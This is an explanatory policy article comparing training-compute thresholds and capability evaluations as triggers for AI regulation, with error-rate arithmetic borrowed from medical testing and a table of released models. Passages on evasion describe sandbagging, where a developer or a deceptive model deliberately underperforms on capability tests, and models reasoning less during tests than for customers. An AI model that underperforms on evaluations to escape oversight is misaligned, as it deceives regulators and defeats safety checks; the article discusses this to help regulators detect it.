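# Combining compute and capability triggers in AI regulation

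## Training compute and capability tests as legal triggers

AI laws in the European Union and some US states place extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Each law needs a trigger, a condition that a model must meet before the duties apply to its developer. The two main criteria are training compute, the amount of computation used to make the model, and the model's abilities, which developers and outside testers measure through capability evaluations. A law can use either criterion or both, and how it combines them affects which models it covers.

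### Signal, line and duty

Whoever drafts a trigger chooses a metric, such as training compute, and sets a threshold, such as 10^25 operations. They separately decide what developers must do if their models cross it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put two questions before these choices: which risks the law should counter, and which models could pose them.

Laws can measure the same thing but set different thresholds and impose different duties. The EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both set their triggers by training compute. The order's threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and it mostly required developers to report to the government. The EU Act also requires developers above its threshold to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate large-scale risks, and secure the models against theft.

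Arguments about triggers often confuse the choice of signal, where to draw the line, and what duty to impose. Someone who complains that a threshold of 10^25 operations covers too many models is objecting to the line, and raising it would address the complaint. A critic who thinks that counting operations reveals little about danger is objecting to the signal, so changing the number won't help. If the worry is the cost of compliance, a lighter duty may solve it without changing the signal or the line.

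### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as multiplying or adding two numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed separately, in FLOP per second.

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the words and word fragments of its training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain where the formula comes from. Each time the model processes a token to make a prediction, it performs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or four more. The total is six operations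 per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the EU threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. With 16 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

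The formula is accurate enough for most purposes. Erben and colleagues found that it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 6% below a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. The formula also reproduces an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that activate only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

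A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Ten thousand chips running at 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 35 days to train the model in the example. When some inputs are guesses, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. That hardly matters for a model far above a threshold, but it could determine whether a model near the threshold counts as above it.

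Sources also disagree about which compute to count. The EU Act's recitals include fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% more compute. That reason is now weaker, since Erben and colleagues put the later stages at roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that received extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

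### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do. General benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. These benchmarks make models easy to compare and show roughly how close a model is to the best models of its time.

Tests for dangerous abilities are narrower. They measure whether a model could break into a protected network, deceive the people overseeing it or help a novice make a biological weapon. Some of these tests are also benchmarks, while others rely on red-teaming, in which experts probe the model at length and adapt their approach to what they find. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that weapons tests are particularly hard to run because they require specialist knowledge,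 touch on national secrets and involve long, complicated tasks.

A high score on a general capability test does not show that a model has a dangerous ability, and a specialised model may have one despite a low score. A statute that refers only to "capabilities" therefore does not specify whether general tests or tests for dangerous abilities apply.

### The two signals compared

In 2024, Heim and Koessler rated a range of possible signals, including training compute and capability tests, on the qualities a regulator would want. The ratings are judgements, which they call a first pass.

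| Quality | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Available before training | Yes, as an estimate | No |
| Available before release | Yes | Yes |
| Outside verification | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | Low to medium |

The only advantage of capability evaluations over training compute as a legal trigger is that they track risk more closely, but the law exists to address that risk. A model's capabilities bear more directly on the harm it could cause than the amount of compute used to train it does.

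Compute can be measured as a single number from data that developers already keep. Capability test results depend on the choice of benchmark, small changes in the wording of questions, and whether the model is tested before or after fine-tuning. A larger difficulty is that tests can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, because a poor result may mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't find the right way to prompt it.

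Training compute and capability test results differ most in when they become available. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the compute before they start. They can also forecast abilities, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. Regulators therefore cannot wait for a test result before imposing a duty that has to apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft.

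Cloud companies bill by chip-hours, so they could in principle confirm a developer's compute figure without seeing how the model works. The rating for outside verification needs a qualification, however, because Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU AI Act gives regulators the authority to obtain that data. Verifying a capability result is harder because the outsider needs access to the model and the skill to repeat the test.

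Resistance to evasion is the most debatable row. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold also gets a weaker model. A test score is easier to manipulate. The developer can choose favourable tests or train the model to do badly on a known one, and a deceptive model might underperform by itself. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, whether the developer or the model is responsible. Compute thresholds also have loopholes. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. Many developers do these things for ordinary engineering reasons, so evasion is hard to tell from good practice.

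### Why both signals are imperfect, and a dispute about compute

Compute is linked to risk through three correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more ability at practical tasks, and more ability tends to bring more risk. The first correlation is fairly regular, and researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. The second is uneven. For example, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The third depends on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope.

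Testing a model directly avoids the first two links but not the third, because two models with the same score can pose different risks if one is available to everyone and the other only to a few vetted laboratories.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known criticism of compute as a signal in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Better data and training methods explain much of this, and techniques applied after training add ability that a FLOP count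 doesn't measure. The count also excludes safety work, so two models with equal compute are treated the same even if only one has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Hooker added that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

Hooker proposed a threshold that moves as models change. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, of which compute would be at most one, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10 percent.

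The comparisons between models use parameter counts, which are only one of the two factors in the formula above. A small model trained on far more text can use more compute than its size suggests. Still, the rise in scores at a fixed size supports Hooker's general point that a model's scale is a poor guide to its ability.

Heim and Koessler replied that the essay lacked nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and misrepresented the laws that contain them. They agreed that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but considered this tolerable if crossing a threshold mainly leads to closer examination, with test results then informing which safeguards a model needs. They also expected the proxy to weaken gradually, if at all. They argued that improvements after training were unlikely to make a model more capable than rivals with orders of magnitude more compute.

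Later evidence supports Hooker on the pace of change. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI, writing with policy staff from Google DeepMind, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model probably built on it through extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although o1 also used more compute on each answer. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote the same year that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. *Beyond Training* found no legal regime that imposes duties based on the compute a model uses when answering.

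Compute remains useful for some purposes. Epoch AI still expected the most advanced abilities to appear where developers use the most compute, and Erben and colleagues recommended it for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim and Koessler's defence holds for that purpose, but it is much weaker if a law uses compute to decide how dangerous a model is or to treat every model below the threshold as safe.

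### Two kinds of mistake

A law is over-inclusive when it regulates a model that does not pose the risk the law targets (a false positive). Erben and colleagues argued that by 2025 the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover previous-generation models that probably posed no systemic risk, and they proposed raising it to 10^26. The problem grows if the threshold stays fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26.

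A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses a model that does pose the risk, which is a false negative. A compute threshold may miss MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites as an example of danger without large scale. When researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. MegaSyn is also a specialised tool, so a law on general-purpose models might not cover it at any compute threshold. Rules for chemical or biological tools may work better in such cases.

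### Four ways to combine the signals

Two hypothetical models show how the combinations differ when the compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The first is the model from the earlier calculation, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and thorough testing finds no worrying capability in it. The second took only 10^24 FLOP, but testers find that it gives real help with building a weapon.

Under an "either" rule, a model is covered if its compute or its test results cross the relevant threshold, so the duties apply to both models.

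A "both" rule imposes duties only when a model exceeds the compute threshold and tests show that it has dangerous capabilities. It therefore exempts a large model with harmless test results, as well as a small model that has dangerous capabilities but was trained with compute below the threshold.

The third structure is a compute trigger that the developer can cancel. Crossing the compute line creates a rebuttable presumption that the model is covered, which stands unless the developer disproves it. The large model starts out covered, and its developer has to present convincing evidence of low capability to release it from the duties. The small model is below the line, so the presumption never applies to it.

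A tiered scheme imposes duties only on models above a compute threshold, and how strict those duties are depends on test results. The developer of the large model would have to test it and report the results, but would avoid the strictest safeguards as long as the tests found nothing alarming. The small model would again face no duties, because it falls below the threshold for mandatory testing.

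## How "either" and "both" rules combine the errors of two tests

The error rates of a rule that combines two imperfect signals follow from the error rates of those signals. Doctors face the same problem when two tests for one disease disagree, and medical statisticians have worked out the arithmetic. The same arithmetic applies to AI laws if a model that poses the targeted risk is treated as a patient who has the disease.

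A test's sensitivity is the share of risky models it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless models it does not flag. Suppose a compute threshold has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, while a capability test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95. These differences are plausible. A capability test should raise fewer false alarms because it measures ability directly, but it may miss more risky models because testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do.

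### When the two tests err independently

Medical statisticians call an "either" rule "believe the positive", because one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, and a "both" rule "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to rule the disease out. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the two rules and how their accuracy depends on the tests.

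The simplest calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that among risky models, a miss by one test does not change the probability of a miss by the other, and the same is true of false alarms among harmless models.

An "either" rule then misses a risky model only if both tests miss it, so the two miss rates multiply. It leaves a harmless model alone only if both tests clear it, so the specificities multiply too. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, with a number for each test:

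"either" sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se1)(1 − Se2)

"either" specificity = Sp1 × Sp2

A "both" rule catches a risky model only if both tests flag it, and wrongly includes a harmless one only if both tests raise a false alarm:

"both" sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

"both" specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2)

With the hypothetical figures, the "either" rule has a sensitivity of 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94 and a specificity of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The "both" rule has a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and a specificity of 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995. Compared with either test alone, the "either" rule misses fewer risky models and wrongly includes more harmless ones, while the "both" rule does the opposite.

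More elaborate rules don't avoid this trade-off. Two tests can give four pairs of results, so there are 16 ways to assign a yes-or-no verdict to all four. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) notes that only three of these rules are efficient if both tests do better than chance: "either", "both", and one of the two tests by itself. The error rates determine which single test is efficient.

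### When the tests make the same mistakes

Real tests rarely err independently. In their textbook chapter on diagnosis, *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, Newman and Kohn (2018) write that departures from independence are "probably the rule rather than the exception".

The compute and capability tests are likely to err on the same models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, draws on research that condensed many benchmark scores into a few measures of general ability. Those measures rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. A harmless model trained with a lot of compute will therefore tend to score well and trigger both tests, while a risky model trained with little compute will tend to score modestly and may trigger neither.

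How much the errors overlap depends on the capability test. Erben and colleagues report that compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and is unreliable for individual tasks. A general benchmark should therefore share more of the compute threshold's errors than a narrow test, such as one that measures whether a model can help build a weapon.

Statisticians represent the overlap with two covariance terms. C+ is the amount by which the share of risky models that both tests flag exceeds Se1 × Se2. C− is the amount by which the share of harmless models that both tests clear exceeds Sp1 × Sp2. Both are zero if the tests err independently. A veterinary study of an intestinal disease in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs and one fecal qPCR*, gives the corrected formulas, which in the notation used here are:

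"either" sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − Se1)(1 − Se2) + C+]

"either" specificity = Sp1 × Sp2 + C−

"both" sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + C+

"both" specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2) + C−]

Positive covariance between the two tests' results among risky models lowers the sensitivity of the "either" rule and raises that of the "both" rule by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by twice the covariance. Positive covariance among non-risky models shrinks the gap in specificity in the same way.

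*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the maximum covariance as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product, and likewise for the specificities. In the hypothetical case, C+ can't exceed 0.7 − 0.56 = 0.14, and C− can't exceed 0.9 − 0.855 = 0.045.

| Overlap of errors | "Either": sensitivity | "Either": specificity | "Both": sensitivity | "Both": specificity |
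|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.855 | 0.56 | 0.995 |
| Half the maximum | 0.87 | 0.878 | 0.63 | 0.973 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

At maximum overlap, every model that the capability test flags is also above the compute threshold. Adding the test to an "either" rule therefore catches no new models, so the rule has the same error rates as the compute threshold alone. The "both" rule has the same error rates as the capability test alone.

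Fanshawe and colleagues give a medical example of this. They studied a stool test that detects traces of blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. A single test had a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.901. If a repeat test erred independently, an "either" rule would raise the sensitivity to 0.990 and lower the specificity to 0.811. With an assumed correlation of 0.75 between the tests, the figures would be 0.922 and 0.878.

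The "either" rule did worse on the actual patients than in any of those estimates. The first test found nine of ten cancers, and the repeat test missed the one the first had missed. The "either" rule therefore left sensitivity at 0.900 and gave false alarms to 48 more of the 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a reliable estimate, but these results show that a second test can add false alarms without finding anything new.

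When two tests both flag the same large, harmless models, an "either" rule counts each of them only once, which helps its specificity. But its sensitivity suffers if both tests miss the same small, risky models. The most useful test to combine with a compute threshold in an "either" rule is therefore one that finds risky models trained with little compute.

### An example with 200 models

Error rates alone don't settle which rule is better, because harmless models may greatly outnumber risky ones. Suppose that a law could apply to 200 models, of which 10 pose the targeted risk and 190 don't. If the signals have the hypothetical error rates above and err independently, the rules would on average produce these results:

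| Rule | Risky models missed | Harmless models included | Share of covered models that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" | 4.4 | 0.95 | 85% |
| Capability alone | 3 | 9.5 | 42% |
| Compute alone | 2 | 19 | 30% |
| "Either" | 0.6 | 27.6 | 25% |

The "either" rule misses almost no risky models, but three quarters of the models it covers are harmless. The "both" rule covers hardly any harmless models but misses nearly half of the risky ones.

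Choosing between the "either" and "both" rules requires deciding how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful inclusion. Let r be the number of wrongful inclusions that are as bad as one miss. A rule's total weighted error is then r times its number of misses, plus its number of wrongful inclusions.

Moving from the "both" rule to the capability test alone catches 1.4 more risky models and wrongly includes 8.55 more harmless ones, or about 6.1 for each extra risky model caught. Moving from there to the "either" rule catches another 2.4 risky models and wrongly includes about 18 more harmless ones, or 7.5 for each. The "both" rule is therefore best if r is below about 6.1, the capability test alone if r is between 6.1 and 7.5, and the "either" rule if r is above 7.5.

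Compute alone never has the lowest loss, because the "both" rule has a lower loss at any r below 7.5 and the "either" rule does at any r above 6.1. Capability is the only single test on the efficient list in this example, though different error rates could put compute there instead.

The value of r depends partly on the duty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds by arguing that requiring developers to register large models has little downside compared with the risks at stake. On that view, wrongly including a model does little harm, so r is high and the "either" rule looks attractive. But the paper says limits on how developers may release models call for careful weighing of costs and benefits. If a wrongful inclusion could keep a useful product off the market, r is lower.

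The break-even points also depend on how common risky models are. If 40 of the 200 models were risky, the break-even points would fall to about 1.3 and 1.6. If only two were risky, they would rise to about 32 and 39, because there would be many more harmless models for each risky one. Two people can therefore agree about the tests and the harm of a miss but favour different rules because they disagree about how many models are risky.

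When the two tests' errors are correlated, r must be higher for the "either" rule to have the lowest expected loss. The threshold is about 8.1 at half the maximum overlap and 9.5 at the maximum, where the rule matches compute alone. It rises because the extra condition catches fewer risky models, and the fall in false alarms doesn't fully make up for this.

### Adding more conditions to an "either" rule

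Lawmakers may want to add further conditions, such as a large number of users or a high score on another test. If the errors are independent, the specificity of an "either" rule is the product of the conditions' specificities, so each new condition lowers it. The rule's miss rate is also the product of the conditions' miss rates, so each new condition has fewer risky models left to catch.

Suppose that every condition is as accurate as the capability test in the example, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95:

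| Number of conditions | Specificity | Risky models missed | Harmless models included | Extra inclusions per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 27.1 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 35.2 | 43 |

If a miss is as bad as ten wrongful inclusions, the second condition is worth adding but the third isn't. If the conditions tend to catch the same risky models, later conditions would catch even fewer that the earlier ones missed.

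The same arithmetic applies inside a capability trigger. If a model qualifies by failing any one of separate safety tests for weapons, hacking and deception, the trigger is an "either" rule with three conditions. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a procedure that works like a "both" rule. A model that scores below a set level (they suggest 65% as an illustration) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, does not count as highly capable and needs no further tests. This leads to fewer false alarms but more chances to miss a capable model.

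### What the example leaves out

Lawmakers can also change the thresholds, which the example holds fixed. If they raised the compute threshold until the test's sensitivity fell to 0.6 and its specificity rose to 0.98, an "either" rule would miss 1.2 risky models and wrongly include about 13. With r at 7, its total cost would be 21.5, compared with 30.5 for the capability test alone and about 32 for each of the original combined rules. In this case, where the threshold is set matters more than the choice between "either" and "both". A lawmaker who wants an "either" rule can avoid some false alarms by making each condition stricter.

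A larger problem is that nobody has a list of which models are truly risky. Medical researchers can compare a test with a later diagnosis, though even that comparison is imperfect. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for cancers missing from the hospital records, their estimate of the stool test's sensitivity fell from 0.900 to 0.817. For AI models, the best evidence of risk is often the capability test itself. If researchers use that test to decide which models are risky, it will appear to make no mistakes. They can still use released models to see where the signals disagree, but not to calculate exact error rates.

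The example also divides models into risky and harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. Missing a model that is slightly too dangerous matters less than missing one that could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, but both count as one miss, and a single value of r doesn't capture the difference. If a rule misses mostly borderline models, counting its misses understates how well it works.

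### When each rule takes effect

The two rules also differ in how early they can impose duties, which the error formulas don't measure. An "either" rule can impose them as soon as one signal crosses its threshold, while a "both" rule can do so only after both signals have crossed theirs.

Compute estimates are available before full capability results, often by months. Erben and colleagues estimate what a developer knows at each stage of developing a large model. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has a rough idea of the model's size and the available hardware. In the last two weeks before training, when the developer commits the hardware, it can estimate the compute with high confidence. Training then typically takes two to six months, and full capability results are available only at the end of training or later.

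Therefore, only an "either" rule, not a "both" rule, can support duties that apply during training. But Erben and colleagues caution that early notice may be of little use for assessing risk, since the model doesn't exist yet. Early notice is mainly useful because it lets regulators prepare and developers take precautions.

The head start applies only to models above the compute threshold. In the 200-model example, the "either" rule catches 9.4 risky models on average. The compute threshold identifies eight of them before training, and only capability tests identify the other 1.4. A "both" rule identifies none of them before training.

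The rules also differ in how many capability tests they need. Böttcher and colleagues show that giving two tests one after the other produces the same error rates as giving them together, but takes fewer tests. Under a "both" rule, a model below the compute threshold can't qualify, so only the 27 models above it need testing. Tiered schemes save effort in the same way. Under an "either" rule, the models above the compute threshold already qualify, so only the other 173 need testing.

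Only two of those 173 models are risky, so finding those two is expensive. The "either" rule reaches its sensitivity of 0.94 only if someone tests the 173 models. If nobody does, the capability condition has no effect and the rule performs no better than compute alone.

### How developers can avoid each rule

The error rates so far are for developers who don't try to change the results. A developer who wants to avoid triggering an "either" rule has to keep both signals below their thresholds, but keeping one below is enough to avoid triggering a "both" rule.

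In the 200-model example, suppose the developers of all ten risky models found a way to avoid being flagged by the capability test. The "either" rule would still catch eight of the models through compute, but the "both" rule would catch none. If the developers all hid their compute instead, the "either" rule would catch seven through the capability test, and the "both" rule would again catch none. Partial evasion also weakens the "both" rule more. If the capability test's sensitivity fell by half, the "either" rule would miss 1.3 risky models and the "both" rule would miss 7.2.

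Compute could be under-counted if a developer reports too low a figure, fails to declare a training run, or splits training between cloud companies so that no single company sees the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared rules in three jurisdictions and found that all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A developer can under-count compute without lying. If it generates 100 training examples with another model and keeps the best one, it could count the compute for all 100 or only for the one it used. Erben and colleagues warn that fraud is also hard to prove because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, though they consider a gap of more than a factor of ten implausible. A developer whose model slightly exceeds the threshold therefore has some room to choose a figure below it.

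Capability results leave more room for manipulation. Besides sandbagging, Hobbhahn and colleagues warn of weak test effort, in which the developer doesn't try hard to bring out an ability the model has. A developer who sandbags could lower the model's performance on every benchmark, or only on the one that would reduce the overall score most.

They propose specifying test procedures in detail, banning training on the test questions, and using statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. If a regulator gets a substantially better result using the developer's stated methods, the regulator's result should count. These measures work best for question-and-answer benchmarks. Tests in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools leave the tester more choices, so weak effort is easier to hide.

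Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor product. That argument is reasonable for general benchmarks but much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is good publicity. A model that underperforms without being directed to also has no commercial reputation to protect.

Weak testing is a particular problem for a "both" rule, even if nobody intends to deceive, because every developer above the compute threshold benefits from not finding a dangerous ability. Under an "either" rule, those developers gain nothing from a poor test, since compute already brings their models under the law. Only developers below the threshold benefit, and in the example they have just two of the ten risky models. The other eight are above the threshold and could escape a "both" rule through weak testing.

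A developer could still evade an "either" rule by lowering both signals at once, for example through the loophole that *Beyond Training* lists for compute used when a model answers. The developer could train a smaller model and let it reason at length for customers but only briefly during the test. Its training compute and test score would both be low, although the product could be highly capable. To close this gap, regulators would have to require tests under conditions at least as favourable as those customers get.

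### Checking reported compute against performance

Compute and general ability tend to rise together, so each can serve as a rough check on the other. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

The method applies scaling laws in reverse. A regulator could estimate from a model's benchmark scores how much compute it probably needed. If the estimate were far above the reported figure, the regulator would ask for the records behind that figure. The method requires no confidential details of the model's design, so regulators could use it to spot-check models whose reported compute is well below the threshold and to look for training runs that developers never declared.

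An unusual score is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the developer lied, because better data or training methods can also produce one. Erben and colleagues cite the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as recent examples of greater efficiency. Small under-counts would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models, so the comparison is better suited to finding a model that used ten times its reported compute than one that used 50% more.

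Erben and colleagues recommend that developers estimate compute by both the formula and the hardware method, and that employees have a protected way to report violations. Regulators could add an estimate based on the electricity used in training. Each additional method makes a false figure harder to sustain, because the developer has to keep all the numbers consistent.

A regulator could also look for models that score unusually low for their reported compute. Such a model may have had a failed training run, or someone may have deliberately made it underperform on the test. Either possibility would justify a closer look before the regulator accepted the score.

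This kind of check helps a "both" rule most. A developer can avoid that rule by lowering only one figure, which leaves a mismatch between compute and performance for the regulator to find. Under an "either" rule, a high score may bring the model under the law whatever compute the developer reports. To avoid that rule, a developer must lower both figures, so the model may look like an ordinary small one and give the regulator no reason to investigate.

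## What released models show about the errors of each rule

Epoch AI publishes both a training-compute estimate and a capability score for many released models. These figures are enough to work out which models a compute threshold and a capability test would each cover, and where the two would differ.

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150. In theory, a ten-point gap is the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale.

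The ECI measures general capability, not risk, so a high-scoring model that a rule "misses" in the comparison below may or may not be dangerous.

### Twelve models under each rule

A score of 145 is a reasonable capability threshold for the comparison. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the end of March 2025, scored about 145, and no model released before 2025 reached that score. The threshold therefore separates recent advanced models from those that were advanced when governments chose compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

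The table's compute estimates and confidence labels come from Epoch AI's database, except those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The scores, with 90% intervals, come from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. The last two columns list the lines each model passes.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI (90% interval) | With compute line at 10^25 | With compute line at 10^26 |
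|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 (121–130) | Compute | Neither |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 129 (125–131) | Compute | Neither |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | 140 (137–141) | Neither | Neither |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 (136–140) | Compute | Compute |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Feb 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 (140–143) | Compute | Neither |
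| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Feb 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 138 (135–139) | Compute | Compute |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 (145–149) | Both | Both |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 (fixed) | Both | Capability |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Sep 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144 (141–158) | Compute | Neither |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 (145–148) | Capability | Capability |
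| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 (147–149) | Capability | Capability |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Own calculation | 149 (147–151) | Capability | Capability |

The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is based on six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

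| Rule | Models covered at 10^25 | Models covered at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 3 |
| Capability alone | 5 | 5 |
| "Either" | 11 | 7 |
| "Both" | 2 | 1 |

These twelve models are a deliberately varied sample, so the proportions are not estimates of error rates. But they show how widely compute and capability can diverge. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 17 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B but took about a ninth of the compute. A compute threshold of 10^25 covers the Llama model but not the DeepSeek one.

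The "either" rule at 10^25 covers every model in the table except DeepSeek-R1, including six below the capability line. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 exempts four of those six (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max) and no high-scoring model. A compute-only rule at that threshold would miss GPT-5, the highest scorer in the table, but the "either" rule covers it because of its test results. An "either" rule can therefore use a higher compute threshold and still miss few capable models, provided that someone tests the models below it.

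The "both" rule covers only Grok 4 and GPT-5 at a compute threshold of 10^25, and only Grok 4 at 10^26. It excludes the older models that have become ordinary, but it also excludes the three efficient Chinese models that score about as well as Grok 4 or better.

### Models close to a line

Several of these classifications could change. An older Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the figure in the table. If the older figure is right, GPT-4.5 falls below 10^26 FLOP and none of the rules covers it at that threshold. Qwen3-Max has a speculative compute estimate and a very wide score interval, so it could fall on either side of both the compute and score thresholds.

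DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 3% more compute to pass 10^25, and that estimate counts only pre-training. If later stages took about 20% of the total, the share Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25. The model would then pass both the compute and capability thresholds, so a "both" rule at 10^25 would cover it. Its legal status could therefore depend on which training stages the law counts.

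The scores of the Chinese models may also be too high. These models are open-weight (anyone can download them), and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions.

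The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-month difference corresponds to nearly five points. Subtracting five points from the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would put all three just below 145. This correction is crude, but it weakens the evidence these models provide against compute thresholds.

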